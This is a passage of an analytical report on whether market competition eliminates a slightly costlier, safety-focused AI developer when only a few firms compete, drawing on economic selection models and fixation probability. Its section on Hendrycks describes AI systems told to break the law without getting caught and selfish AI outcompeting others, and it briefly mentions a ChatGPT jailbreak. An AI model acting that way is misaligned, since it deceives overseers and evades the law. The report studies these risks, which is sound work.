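# Can market selection eliminate a slightly costlier AI firm when only a few compete?

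## Safety costs, market selection and chance: the basic ideas

Market selection is the process by which firms that perform better survive and grow while others shrink or close. Economists usually consider it a benefit of competition because it removes wasteful producers. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it more often appears as a threat. Some developers spend more than others on making their systems safe, and a common argument holds that the market will eliminate those that spend more. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends largely on how developers build it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so he is not a neutral source. But if he is right, it matters which developers are still operating in ten years.

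The market selection argument fits best in markets with hundreds of sellers. In December 2026 there were only three to six frontier AI firms, meaning companies whose best models were at or close to the highest capability available. With so few firms, luck may matter more than a small difference in costs.

### What safety costs a developer

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Researchers call the cost of this work the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines it as the additional cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned one. A developer can choose to avoid this cost by building an unaligned system.

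Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the cost into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- **Development:** researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from such ratings, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20 per cent of the development cost of GPT-3, the model underneath it. He thought most of this cost did not depend on a model's size, so the percentage need not hold for today's much larger systems.
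- **Time to deployment:** the wait between having a trained model and having one fit for release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once the team could reuse its data and code.
- **Performance:** any loss of ability in the product itself, which Leike converts into computing power. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its less safe twin, every reply takes twice the computing power, a tax of 100 per cent.

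On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to build stronger safeguards against hacking, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei said he might extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company therefore gives up any income the new models would have added during the pause but keeps the income from its existing ones.

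Safety can also mean turning customers away. Anthropic refused terms that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and by late October the company had asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, so refusing one buyer may cost a company much more than that buyer's contract.

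In this report, the careful firm is one that bears a safety cost its rivals do not. Its cost gap is the lasting disadvantage that results, which is conveniently measured as a difference in annual growth. If the rivals grow by 30 per cent in a year and the careful firm grows by 28 per cent, the gap is two percentage points. A single six-week delay does not create a cost gap, though repeated delays could.

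### The argument in steps

1. Safety work costs a developer money, computing power, time or customers, and a rival can do without it.
2. The developer who pays must charge more, offer less or release later, and so grows more slowly.
3. In a competitive market, firms that grow more slowly lose out to firms that grow faster.
4. Careful developers therefore disappear, and the market passes to those who did not pay.

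This is a special case of the economist Milton Friedman's 1953 argument about selection among firms in general. Whether it holds affects how to respond to the tax. The EA Forum entry credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with distinguishing two responses, which are finding ways to get developers to pay the tax and making it smaller. If selection reliably removed every firm that paid, persuading individual firms to pay would be wasted effort.

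People often claim that safety slows a firm down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, says cautiously that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". Leike went further and suggested that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who build on a model through a programming interface can easily switch supplier. His example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator with conservative safeguards. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. Leike called this only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. OpenAI also survived the setback, and its revenue was running at about $70 billion a year by November 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*.

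Developers use the argument too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, says that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. The same passage concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a similar argument in the prospectus, where Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI comes to improve itself, and treats slowing frontier development as a task for the whole industry. These statements are not strong evidence, because a company that wants to relax a promise has an incentive to find the argument convincing, and because Anthropic announced a delay of its own five weeks after the prospectus appeared.

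Safety may not cost a firm anything on balance. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without alignment training, and human raters significantly preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Alignment made the product better in this case, so the alignment tax was negative. The comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may well cost something.

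Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The provider, however, might invest too little, because it did not receive the full value of its safety work. Frontier AI firms are in the provider's position, so the encouraging result for product firms gives little reassurance about them. Because the model has only one provider, it also doesn't show how competition between providers would affect their investment in safety.

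If the cost gap is real but small, the argument depends on how reliably a small difference in growth leads to a difference in survival.

### The firms at the frontier

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into one index. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57, Google's 50 and the Chinese firm Moonshot's 46. If frontier firms are those whose best model scores at least 50, there are three, but lowering the cutoff to 45 raises the count to at least four.

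Meta is harder to place. Its Muse Wonder model led one of the nine evaluations, and it does well with ordinary users. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers from two models, Google held first place in the week to 22 November with 1,527 points, Meta fourth with 1,511 and Anthropic seventh with 1,503. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of large models by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the best Chinese model, from Moonshot, was 22nd with 1,488 points and Alibaba's best was 26th with 1,484. On the usual reading of such scores, the 39-point gap between Google and Moonshot means that voters would prefer Google's answer about 56 times in 100. Including Meta and Moonshot on this basis gives five firms, and Alibaba is only four points behind Moonshot, so it is hard to exclude a sixth. IT之家 cautions that the votes measure taste rather than ability, which is a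 reason to count fewer firms.

Parekh gives the narrowest count, calling the frontier a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems too narrow, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the results of the October index but came first in the user vote a month later. Firms have entered and left this group before and will again, but three to six firms is the right range for a calculation about survival.

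### What "eliminated" can mean

In the plainest sense, elimination means that the firm closes, either because it runs out of money or because a buyer takes it over and winds it up. This is very unlikely for the largest developers. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic, out of $141 billion raised.

Elimination can also mean that a firm shrinks to a negligible share of the market. The firm still trades, perhaps profitably in some niche, but it sells so little frontier AI that its practices no longer affect how the technology turns out. This definition needs a threshold, such as one per cent of the market, and the choice of threshold affects how long elimination takes.

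A careful firm can also disappear by dropping its costly practice, even if the company itself thrives. Writers who speak of a "race to the bottom" mostly mean this. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), one company cuts safety testing to release sooner, and the others come under pressure to match it. No firm has to close, and the change can be fast because a board can change a policy in an afternoon. Fear of closing may cause the change, however. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI start-ups, despite their high valuations, feel pressure to survive on top of the race for dominance, and that this further reduces their care about extreme risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, sees a similar pressure coming from stock-market investors.

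Anthropic's record shows how much these meanings can differ. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. A new version replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.1 instead commits the company to certain delays if it is clearly in the lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Two later revisions dealt with other matters, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

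Over the same year, the company's revenue rose to a rate of about $81 billion, ahead of OpenAI, according to Parekh's figures. Anthropic was therefore far from elimination in the first two senses. The case is less clear in the third sense. Anthropic had dropped one costly practice and named competition as a reason, but its policy leaves it free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it did hold a model back in November.

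### Selection and drift in a bag of balls

Population geneticists use a simple model to separate the effect of a handicap from the effect of luck. A bag holds two red balls and two blue balls. At each step, we pick one of the four balls at random and copy it. We then pick one of the same four at random, possibly the same ball, and replace it with the copy, so the bag always holds four.

Starting with two red and two blue balls, the first step has a one in four chance of giving three reds and a one in four chance of giving three blues. Otherwise nothing changes. Eventually, after about nine steps on average, one colour fills the bag, and the mix can no longer change because there is no ball of the other colour left to copy. One colour vanishes even though neither had an advantage. A change in the mix of types that comes from chance rather than from differences in fitness is called drift.

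Fitness is the expected rate at which a type survives and multiplies, relative to its competitors. Suppose red has a fitness of 0.98, so the hand picks a given red ball for copying 98 times for every 100 times it picks a given blue one. This steady bias towards blue is selection. In the bag of four, it lowers red's chance of filling the bag only slightly, from 50 per cent to 49.

If the bag instead holds a thousand balls, half red and half blue, and red has the same 2 per cent handicap, the standard formula gives red about a 1 in 24,000 chance of filling the bag. Each draw shifts the mix by only a tenth of a percentage point, and a colour must gain 500 balls to win. Over so many draws, good and bad luck largely cancel, while the small bias adds up. In the small bag, a colour needs to gain only two balls, so the contest ends before a 2 per cent bias has much effect.

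It isn't clear which bag the AI market resembles, because it has three to six firms but millions of customers. If those customers came and went independently, luck would average out as it does in the bag of a thousand. If single events move all of a firm's business at once, luck averages out less, because the number of independent events is closer to the number of firms. A failed model could be such an event. The presidential order against Anthropic came close for one class of customer, since it covered every federal agency at once. Unlike balls, firms also have savings and can copy one another's habits.

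The small bag also shows that a high risk of elimination is not, by itself, evidence of selection. If the bag starts with one red ball and three blue ones, all of equal fitness, each ball's line (the ball and its copies) has a 75 per cent chance of dying out, because only one line can fill the bag. If red's fitness is again 0.98, its line's chance of dying out rises to 75.75 per cent, and each blue line's falls to 74.75 per cent. The red line will probably die out, but its handicap makes that only one percentage point more likely than for a blue line. For AI firms, the question is therefore how much more likely the careful firm is to be eliminated than an equally placed cheaper one, given the cost gap, the number of firms, the span of years and the level of noise (the size of the random swings in each firm's fortunes).

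## The case that competition removes the costlier firm

In 1953, Milton Friedman used a selection argument to defend economists' assumption that firms act as if they maximise profit, although hardly any manager does the calculations this would take. He argued that the managers' reasoning made no difference. A firm might set its prices by habit or by chance, but if its choices happened to be profitable, "the business will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". Otherwise it would lose resources and "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from the outside". Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, quote this passage as the core of what economists call the market selection hypothesis. According to the *Special Issue Introduction* to a 2017 issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, Armen Alchian had made a milder claim in 1950,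 that selection favours the relatively better firms and need not produce the best possible ones.

Friedman's argument applies regardless of why a firm earns less. A developer that spends $100 million on safety tests its customers don't value has that much less to expand with, just as if it had wasted the money on a bad advertising campaign.

### Growth out of profit

Blume and Easley associate the usual account of how resources move between firms with the economist Sidney Winter. Winter's *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) built a formal model of selection in a competitive industry. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which he wrote with Richard Nelson, the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out of business. The mechanism is retained earnings, the profit a firm keeps instead of paying out to its owners. A firm with higher costs keeps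 less, so it buys less equipment and hires fewer people, and the next year it earns its lower return on a smaller business.

Suppose two AI developers each have $10 billion and spend all of it on computing power, data and staff. The cheaper firm turns its $10 billion into $13 billion of revenue in a year. The other, more careful firm gets only $12.7 billion because of its safety costs. Both reinvest all their revenue each year and keep earning the same returns. After ten years the cheaper firm has $138 billion and the careful firm has $109 billion. The careful firm has grown more than tenfold, but it started the same size as its rival and is now about a fifth smaller.

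The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population, gives the general rule. A firm's market share is its size divided by the size of the whole market. The firm grows at its own rate and the market grows at the average rate of all the firms in it, so the share grows at the difference between the two:

> change in share per year = share × (the firm's growth rate − the average growth rate)

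In symbols, ds/dt = s(g − ḡ), where s is the firm's share, g is its growth rate, and ḡ is the share-weighted average growth rate of all firms. One of Blume and Easley's examples has the same form, with a firm's share of total capital next period equal to its current share multiplied by its return relative to the average return.

If four firms each start with 25 per cent of the market, and three grow at 30 per cent a year while the careful firm grows at 27 per cent, the average growth rate is 29.25 per cent. The careful firm grows 2.25 points more slowly than the average and loses 2.25 per cent of its share in the first year, about half a percentage point of the market. After ten years its share has fallen to about 20 per cent. Its size relative to each rival halves in about 23 years.

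These figures and the table assume continuous growth, and the table starts from four equal firms. If growth instead compounds once a year, as in the example of the two developers, a three-point gap at these growth rates takes about 30 years to halve the careful firm's relative size.

| Cost gap (percentage points of growth a year) | Careful firm's share after 10 years | Years until it is half the size of each rival | Years until its share falls below 1% |
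|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 69 | 350 |
| 3 | 19.8% | 23 | 117 |
| 10 | 10.9% | 7 | 35 |
| 30 | 1.6% | 2.3 | 12 |

On this arithmetic, the careful firm always loses eventually, however small the gap. But a gap of three points would take more than a century to push it below one per cent of the market, and ChatGPT is four years old. Selection removes the firm within a business-planning horizon only if the gap is ten points or more, or if something other than slower growth drives it out.

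The careful firm halves in size relative to each rival in 23 years, whether it has three rivals or three hundred. The number of rivals has no effect here because the equation leaves out luck. Once luck is included, the number of rivals starts to matter.

### What Blume and Easley proved

The replicator equation takes growth rates as given. In a real market, those rates depend on prices, which change as some firms expand and others shrink. Lawrence Blume and David Easley therefore built a model of a whole economy, with workers, owners, prices and several goods, to find out whether Friedman's conclusion still holds.

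In the first version, each firm has one owner, and nobody can borrow or invest in anyone else's firm. The owner spends some of the firm's revenue on personal consumption and the rest on inputs for next year's production. A firm may follow almost any rule, sensible or not, in deciding what to produce. Doubling the inputs doubles the output, so large firms have no built-in advantage.

Friedman's claim holds in this economy. Suppose a profit-maximising firm and another firm have equally patient owners. If the maximiser's return is never lower than the other firm's, and exceeds it again and again by at least some fixed percentage, however small, the other firm's share of all capital shrinks towards zero. The other firm's owner is right to let it shrink, because a dollar in the business earns so little compared with what it earns elsewhere in the economy that spending it is the better choice.

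The theorem implies that even a small cost disadvantage eventually drives out the careful firm, provided the two owners are equally patient. In Blume and Easley's worked examples, owners reinvest a constant fraction of revenue, and more patient owners reinvest more. Suppose the careful developer from the earlier example, which earns $1.27 on each dollar, reinvests 95 per cent of its revenue, while the rival earns $1.30 and reinvests 92 per cent. The careful firm's capital then grows by 20.7 per cent a year and the rival's by 19.6 per cent, so the costlier firm drives out the cheaper one.

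A firm can also survive by being the only maker of something people want. If the firm began to shrink, the price of its product would rise until making it was profitable again. A careful developer would have some of this protection if its model were the only one that hospitals trusted, but none if its model were interchangeable with four others.

Even where only profit-maximisers survive, the economy need not end up efficient. In one of Blume and Easley's simulations, two efficient firms each specialise in one of two goods that consumers want in nearly fixed proportions. Whenever one specialist grows too large, it floods the market with its good and takes a heavy loss, and the following year the same happens to the other. Two less efficient firms with more mixed output end up with the whole market, presumably because the price swings hurt them less. When an entrepreneur with one of the better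 technologies then enters against the two survivors, it loses everything, even if it starts with a third of the economy's capital. So selection can remove a firm with better technology as well as one with worse. The likely cause, which Nelson and Winter had already identified, is that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with market conditions. For example, a safety practice that loses money in a quiet year might pay for itself in a year with a serious accident.

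The second version of the model adds capital markets, so owners can lend and can invest in any firm. If all investors forecast perfectly, they put no money into inferior firms, and those firms never open. No selection takes place, because investors choose correctly from the start, so the result only appears to support Friedman.

If investors disagree, a firm's survival depends on who is backing it. Blume and Easley give an example with two investors. One expects the prices that would hold if everybody were rational. The other always puts 87.5 per cent of savings into a good technology and the rest into a bad one, which produces a fifth less than an available alternative. The second investor goes broke only if the first starts with more than 99.94 per cent of the wealth. Otherwise the large stake in the good technology earns enough to make up for the bad one's lower output, and the bad technology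 keeps its funding indefinitely. An investor who could forecast correctly whatever everyone else did would eventually win in examples like this one, but Blume and Easley think nobody can be expected to do that. They conclude that the capital-markets version of the selection hypothesis does even worse than the retained-earnings version.

Frontier AI firms belong in the second version. The money Anthropic has raised from investors is the "addition of resources from the outside" that Friedman treated as the exception. Investors who believe that safety will be profitable, or who simply care about it, can keep a careful developer growing for as long as their money lasts. But if they come to believe that careful firms lose, they can withhold the next round of funding, and the firm then faces a crisis within months instead of a slow decline over decades. When firms can raise outside capital, the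 beliefs of a few large investors may matter more than a three-point cost gap.

### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the selection argument to AI systems as well as to the companies that make them. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because there are many of them, developers build new ones from old ones, and some find more users. Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own design at the expense of others, whether intended or not. If selection becomes a dominant force in AI development, the most influential systems will probably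 be selfish.

The pressure comes from competition between developers and between their customers. Hendrycks imagines one company that instructs its AI never to break the law and another that instructs its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can and a few things more, so it gets better results on average. Companies that hold back lose business, and those with weaker designs copy stronger ones. A responsible developer can't solve this alone, because "others will build less altruistic agents who will outcompete the altruistic ones".

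Hendrycks's main evidence is the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, about twenty years later, learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models learned skills that their makers had not anticipated, and within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to produce bomb-making instructions. At each step developers gained performance and gave up some transparency and control. Hendrycks grants that there are economic incentives to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance has outweighed them.

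This history is weak evidence about small cost gaps because the new method's advantage was enormous. Deep Blue could play only chess, while AlphaZero could play several games and would have beaten Deep Blue at chess. The field gave up transparency for that advantage, but it might not do so for a three per cent cost advantage.

Lewontin's conditions don't settle the matter either, because they don't account for size. The bag of four balls met all three conditions, yet red's small handicap hardly changed its chances. The economist Tyler Cowen made a related complaint in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, but that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without using one.

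Hendrycks has a good answer to the long waiting times in the table. Selection compounds with each generation, and AI systems have short generations. If a design with fewer safeguards gains one per cent on its competitors in each generation, and there are twenty generations a year, the gap grows by about 20 per cent a year. But this applies to designs, and a company can replace its designs many times without closing. The argument is therefore stronger for the loss of safety practices inside firms than for the disappearance of careful firms.

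In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that a process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. They think it matters most whether selection is blind or done by someone with foresight. Their main example is dog breeding. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding, and developers similarly decide which AI systems to continue and which to scrap. Firms also constantly borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection. They don't claim that this makes AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be a grave danger.

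Foresight does not obviously help a careful firm, though. A board that expects to lose customers may drop a safety practice before any leave, which would make selection faster. Boudry and Friederich recognise that competition can produce results that no company intended, and they look to other dangerous technologies for evidence. Flying became much safer while airlines competed hard, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would lower its standards.

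In the Pan Am case, the market helped to remove the less careful firm. But airlines mostly did not face the careful developer's problem of bearing a safety cost that rivals avoid. When passengers choose an airline for its safety record, safety pays for itself, and when a regulator makes every airline fit the same equipment, they all bear the cost. The aviation record is therefore a good reason to doubt that safety must put a firm at a cost disadvantage, but it is weak evidence about what happens to a firm that has one. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI may be harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has many more uses and ways to fail, and engineers understand its inner workings less well.

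### When each firm can hurt the others

Friedman's argument works best when each firm is too small to affect the others. With three to six firms, one firm's decisions can change the price that all of them receive. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this can overturn Friedman's conclusion. In what Schaffer called spiteful behaviour, a firm gives up some of its own profit but lowers its competitors' profits by more. Its own chance of survival falls, but it becomes more likely to survive than they are.

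In a simple example with two firms, each chooses how much to produce, and the price margin, which is the price minus the cost of making one unit, equals 12 minus their combined output. If both produce 4 units, the margin is 12 − 8 = 4, and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If one raised its output to 5 while the other stayed at 4, it would earn 5 × 3 = 15.

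Now one firm raises its output to 6. Combined output is 10 and the margin falls to 2. The expanding firm earns 6 × 2 = 12, which is 4 less than before, but its rival earns 4 × 2 = 8, which is 8 less. The expansion is a mistake if only the firm's own profit matters, but it succeeds if the less profitable firm closes or loses its investors to the other.

Expanding in small steps costs a firm very little. Raising output from 4 to 4.1 costs the expanding firm 0.01 and its rival 0.40. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006) explain in *Economic Darwinism* that the lower price hurts both firms, but the expanding firm recovers part of its loss by selling more units. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more than its rival. The process therefore stops only when both firms produce 6 units, where price equals cost and neither makes a profit. Economists call this the competitive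 outcome because a market with a great many sellers would produce it.

Spite gives much less advantage in a large population, because harming one competitor hardly changes the average. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) point out in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* that the standard replicator model rules out spite altogether, and they propose a version in which selection depends on local contests. In a small market, the firms' aims also matter. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025) compare two firms that maximise profit with two that compete for a fixed prize by trying to be unbeatable, in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*. The second pair is closer to AI developers who believe that the first company to build a vastly superior AI will dominate the industry.

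### What spite means for a careful firm

A careful firm can survive a safety cost if the cost is higher for its rivals. Suppose safety tests add 1 to the careful firm's cost per unit and nothing to its rival's, and each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other does. The careful firm earns about 11 and the rival about 19. If a new law requires both firms to run the tests, and the rival must pay 2 per unit because it has no testing team, the careful firm produces 4 units and earns 16, the same as when neither firm paid for safety. The rival produces 3 units and earns 9.

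Selection discourages safety work that helps rivals. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen proved that firms concerned only with their own profit do too little of any activity that benefits other firms, and that selection on relative success leads to even less. Such firms also do too much of any activity that harms others, and selection leads to even more. A developer that publishes a safety technique its competitors can use at once gains no advantage over them, even if the technique also improves its own product. Price cuts harm rivals, so by the same reasoning, selection among a few firms favours cutting prices past the point where it raises a firm's own profit.

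A rival can also sacrifice some of its own profit to try to drive the careful firm out in a price war. Suppose again that the careful firm's cost is higher by 1 per unit. If the rival produces 11 units, it makes 1 on each, and the careful firm can't sell anything without a loss. The rival still earns 11 a year, compared with the 19 it would earn without a price war. If the careful firm leaves the market, the rival can cut its output to 6 and earn 36 a year. Against a firm with costs as low as its own, the rival would have to produce 12 units and earn nothing for as long as the war lasted.

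The size of the cost gap matters a great deal. If the careful firm's extra cost is 0.1 per unit instead of 1, the rival must produce 11.9 units to shut it out and earns only 1.2 during the war, compared with about 16 in peace. That is barely more than it would earn fighting a firm with equal costs. A company willing to give up that much to remove a slightly costlier competitor would probably do the same to one with no safety costs. A small safety cost therefore adds little to the danger that price wars already pose to firms in concentrated markets. An attack is also less attractive when there are several firms, because the attacker pays for the war and the other survivors share in the higher prices afterwards.

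### The same result from copying

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, reached Schaffer's competitive outcome without any firm having to close. Firms copy whichever firm earns the most, and occasionally one tries something at random. In the example, both firms start at 4 units and earn 16. One tries 6 units and earns 12, while its rival earns 8. The rival sees that the larger producer earns more and copies it, and both then earn nothing. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other kinds of competition, including contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize.

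Vega-Redondo's theorem assumes that all firms have the same costs, so it doesn't directly cover a costlier firm. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, found that the theorem fails with even the slightest difference in costs. In the long run, the firms spend some of their time at every outcome in which they all act alike, including outcomes with sizeable profits. One reason is that a lower-cost firm can cut its output a little and still earn more than its costlier rival, so the rival copies the cut. But in the paper's experiments testing this fragility, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

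Their experiments are bad news for a careful firm that relies on high margins to pay for safety. When each firm in the example produces 4 units, the margin of 4 covers an extra safety cost of 1 per unit. When each produces 6, the price only covers the cheaper firm's costs, and the careful firm loses 1 on every unit it sells. A frontier developer can therefore cover a small safety cost for decades if competition leaves prices well above cost, but it will need outside money if prices fall to the cheapest firm's cost.

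## The case that chance decides when firms are few: fixation probability

The replicator equation leaves out chance. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) explains that the equation essentially describes an infinitely large population, and that it isn't clear in advance when it will be a good guide to a finite one. Population geneticists have studied chance since the 1920s, because the survival of a gene in a small herd depends partly on which animals happen to breed. They calculate a type's fixation probability, the chance that a type now held by one or a few members of a population will spread to all of them, and the same calculation works for a small industry.

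### The Moran process

The bag of coloured balls was an example of the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs* (2024) describes it as a fundamental tool for understanding drift in finite populations. Applied to an industry, the model has a fixed number of places, N, with one firm in each. At each step, a copy of one firm takes over a place picked at random, possibly the original's own. A firm's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness.

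Suppose one careful firm with a fitness of 0.97 competes with three firms that each have a fitness of 1. The chance of copying the careful firm is 0.97/3.97, and the chance of removing one of the other three is 3/4. Multiplying the two gives an 18.3 per cent chance that the market has two careful firms after the first step. The chance of copying one of the others and removing the careful firm is 3/3.97 × 1/4, or 18.9 per cent. In the remaining 62.8 per cent of cases, a firm replaces itself or another of its own kind, so the mix stays the same.

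The careful firm is therefore almost as likely to double its presence at the first step as to vanish. A loss is about 1.03 times (1/0.97) as likely as a gain. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, shows that this ratio is always 1/r, where r is the type's fitness relative to the others, however many places the type holds.

The ratio is also 1/r if the handicap affects removal instead of copying, so that each careful firm is 1/r times as likely to be removed as each of the others. This makes the model easier to apply to companies, because high costs seem more likely to close a firm than to discourage others from copying it.

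### From one step to the final outcome

Let φᵢ be the chance that the careful type eventually fills the market if it now holds i of the N places. Then φ₀ = 0, because a type with no places can never win, and φ_N = 1, because a type with all N places has already won.

In between, the chance of winning must equal the average of the chances after the next step, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The steps that change nothing cancel out of this equation. Because a loss is 1/r times as likely as a gain, what remains is

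> φ₂ − φ₁ = (1/r) × (φ₁ − φ₀)

and the same relation holds further up, with φ₃ − φ₂ equal to 1/r times φ₂ − φ₁. The first place adds φ₁ to the chance of winning, the second adds φ₁/r, and the third adds φ₁/r². All N additions together must take the chance from 0 to 1, which gives

> φ₁ × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1

The sum in brackets is a geometric series, so the fixation probability of a single member is

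> φ₁ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

If r is 1, this last expression becomes 0/0, so φ₁ has to be calculated from the series. Every term in the series is 1, so the sum is N and φ₁ is 1/N. The closed formula also approaches 1/N as r approaches 1. With equal fitness, each firm's line has the same chance of filling the market.

If one of four firms is careful and has r = 0.97, the series is 1 + 1.031 + 1.063 + 1.096 = 4.189. The careful firm's chance of taking over is 1/4.189, or 23.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if r were 1.

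### How the number of firms changes the effect of a cost gap

| Number of firms | Chance with equal costs | Chance with r = 0.97 | Part of the equal-cost chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 32.3% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 23.9% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.15% | 85% |

With three to six firms, a 3 per cent handicap lowers the careful firm's chance of taking over by about one percentage point. With a hundred firms, the same handicap removes most of that chance. The handicap compounds across the terms of the series, entering the second term once, the third twice and the hundredth 99 times. With few firms, the series has few terms, so the handicap compounds little.

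A small gap reduces the costlier firm's fixation probability by a fraction of about (N − 1)/2 times the gap, where N is the number of firms. With four firms the multiplier is 1.5, so a gap of 3 per cent lowers the probability by about 4.5 per cent of its original value.

The market's small size gives much less protection when the gap is large. With four firms throughout, the figures are:

| Relative fitness of the careful firm | Chance that its line takes over |
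|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.97 | 23.9% |
| 0.9 | 21.2% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |

In a market of four, a firm with half its rivals' fitness has about a quarter of the chance of taking over the market that it would have on equal terms. The outcome depends roughly on the number of firms multiplied by the fitness gap, so a small gap in a crowded market can have the same effect as a large gap in a market of four. A 3 per cent gap among a hundred firms reduces the less fit firm's chance by the same proportion as a gap of about 60 per cent among four.

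Small advantages have just as little effect. If safety attracts customers and gives the careful firm a fitness of 1.03, its chance of fixation among four firms rises only to 26.1 per cent.

### Kimura, Ohta and the drift barrier

The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a general version of this result for large populations. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, considered a single new gene with a small constant advantage s, in a population of N breeding individuals who each carry two copies of every gene. Its fixation probability is approximately

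> 2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

If s is close to zero, this comes to 1/(2N), the same chance of taking over that each of the 2N gene copies has. If N is very large and the gene is helpful, it comes to 2s. A gene with a 1 per cent advantage therefore dies out about 98 times in 100, even in an enormous population, because it starts as a single copy and can be lost by chance early on.

Population size matters greatly for harmful genes, and it enters the formula only through the product of N and s. In 1973 the geneticist Tomoko Ohta built the nearly neutral theory on this point. She proposed that many mutations are slightly harmful, with disadvantages close to one divided by the effective population size. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would show as much random change as the real one. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* describes the resulting prediction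 that slightly harmful changes should accumulate if a population's effective size falls, because selection no longer removes them efficiently.

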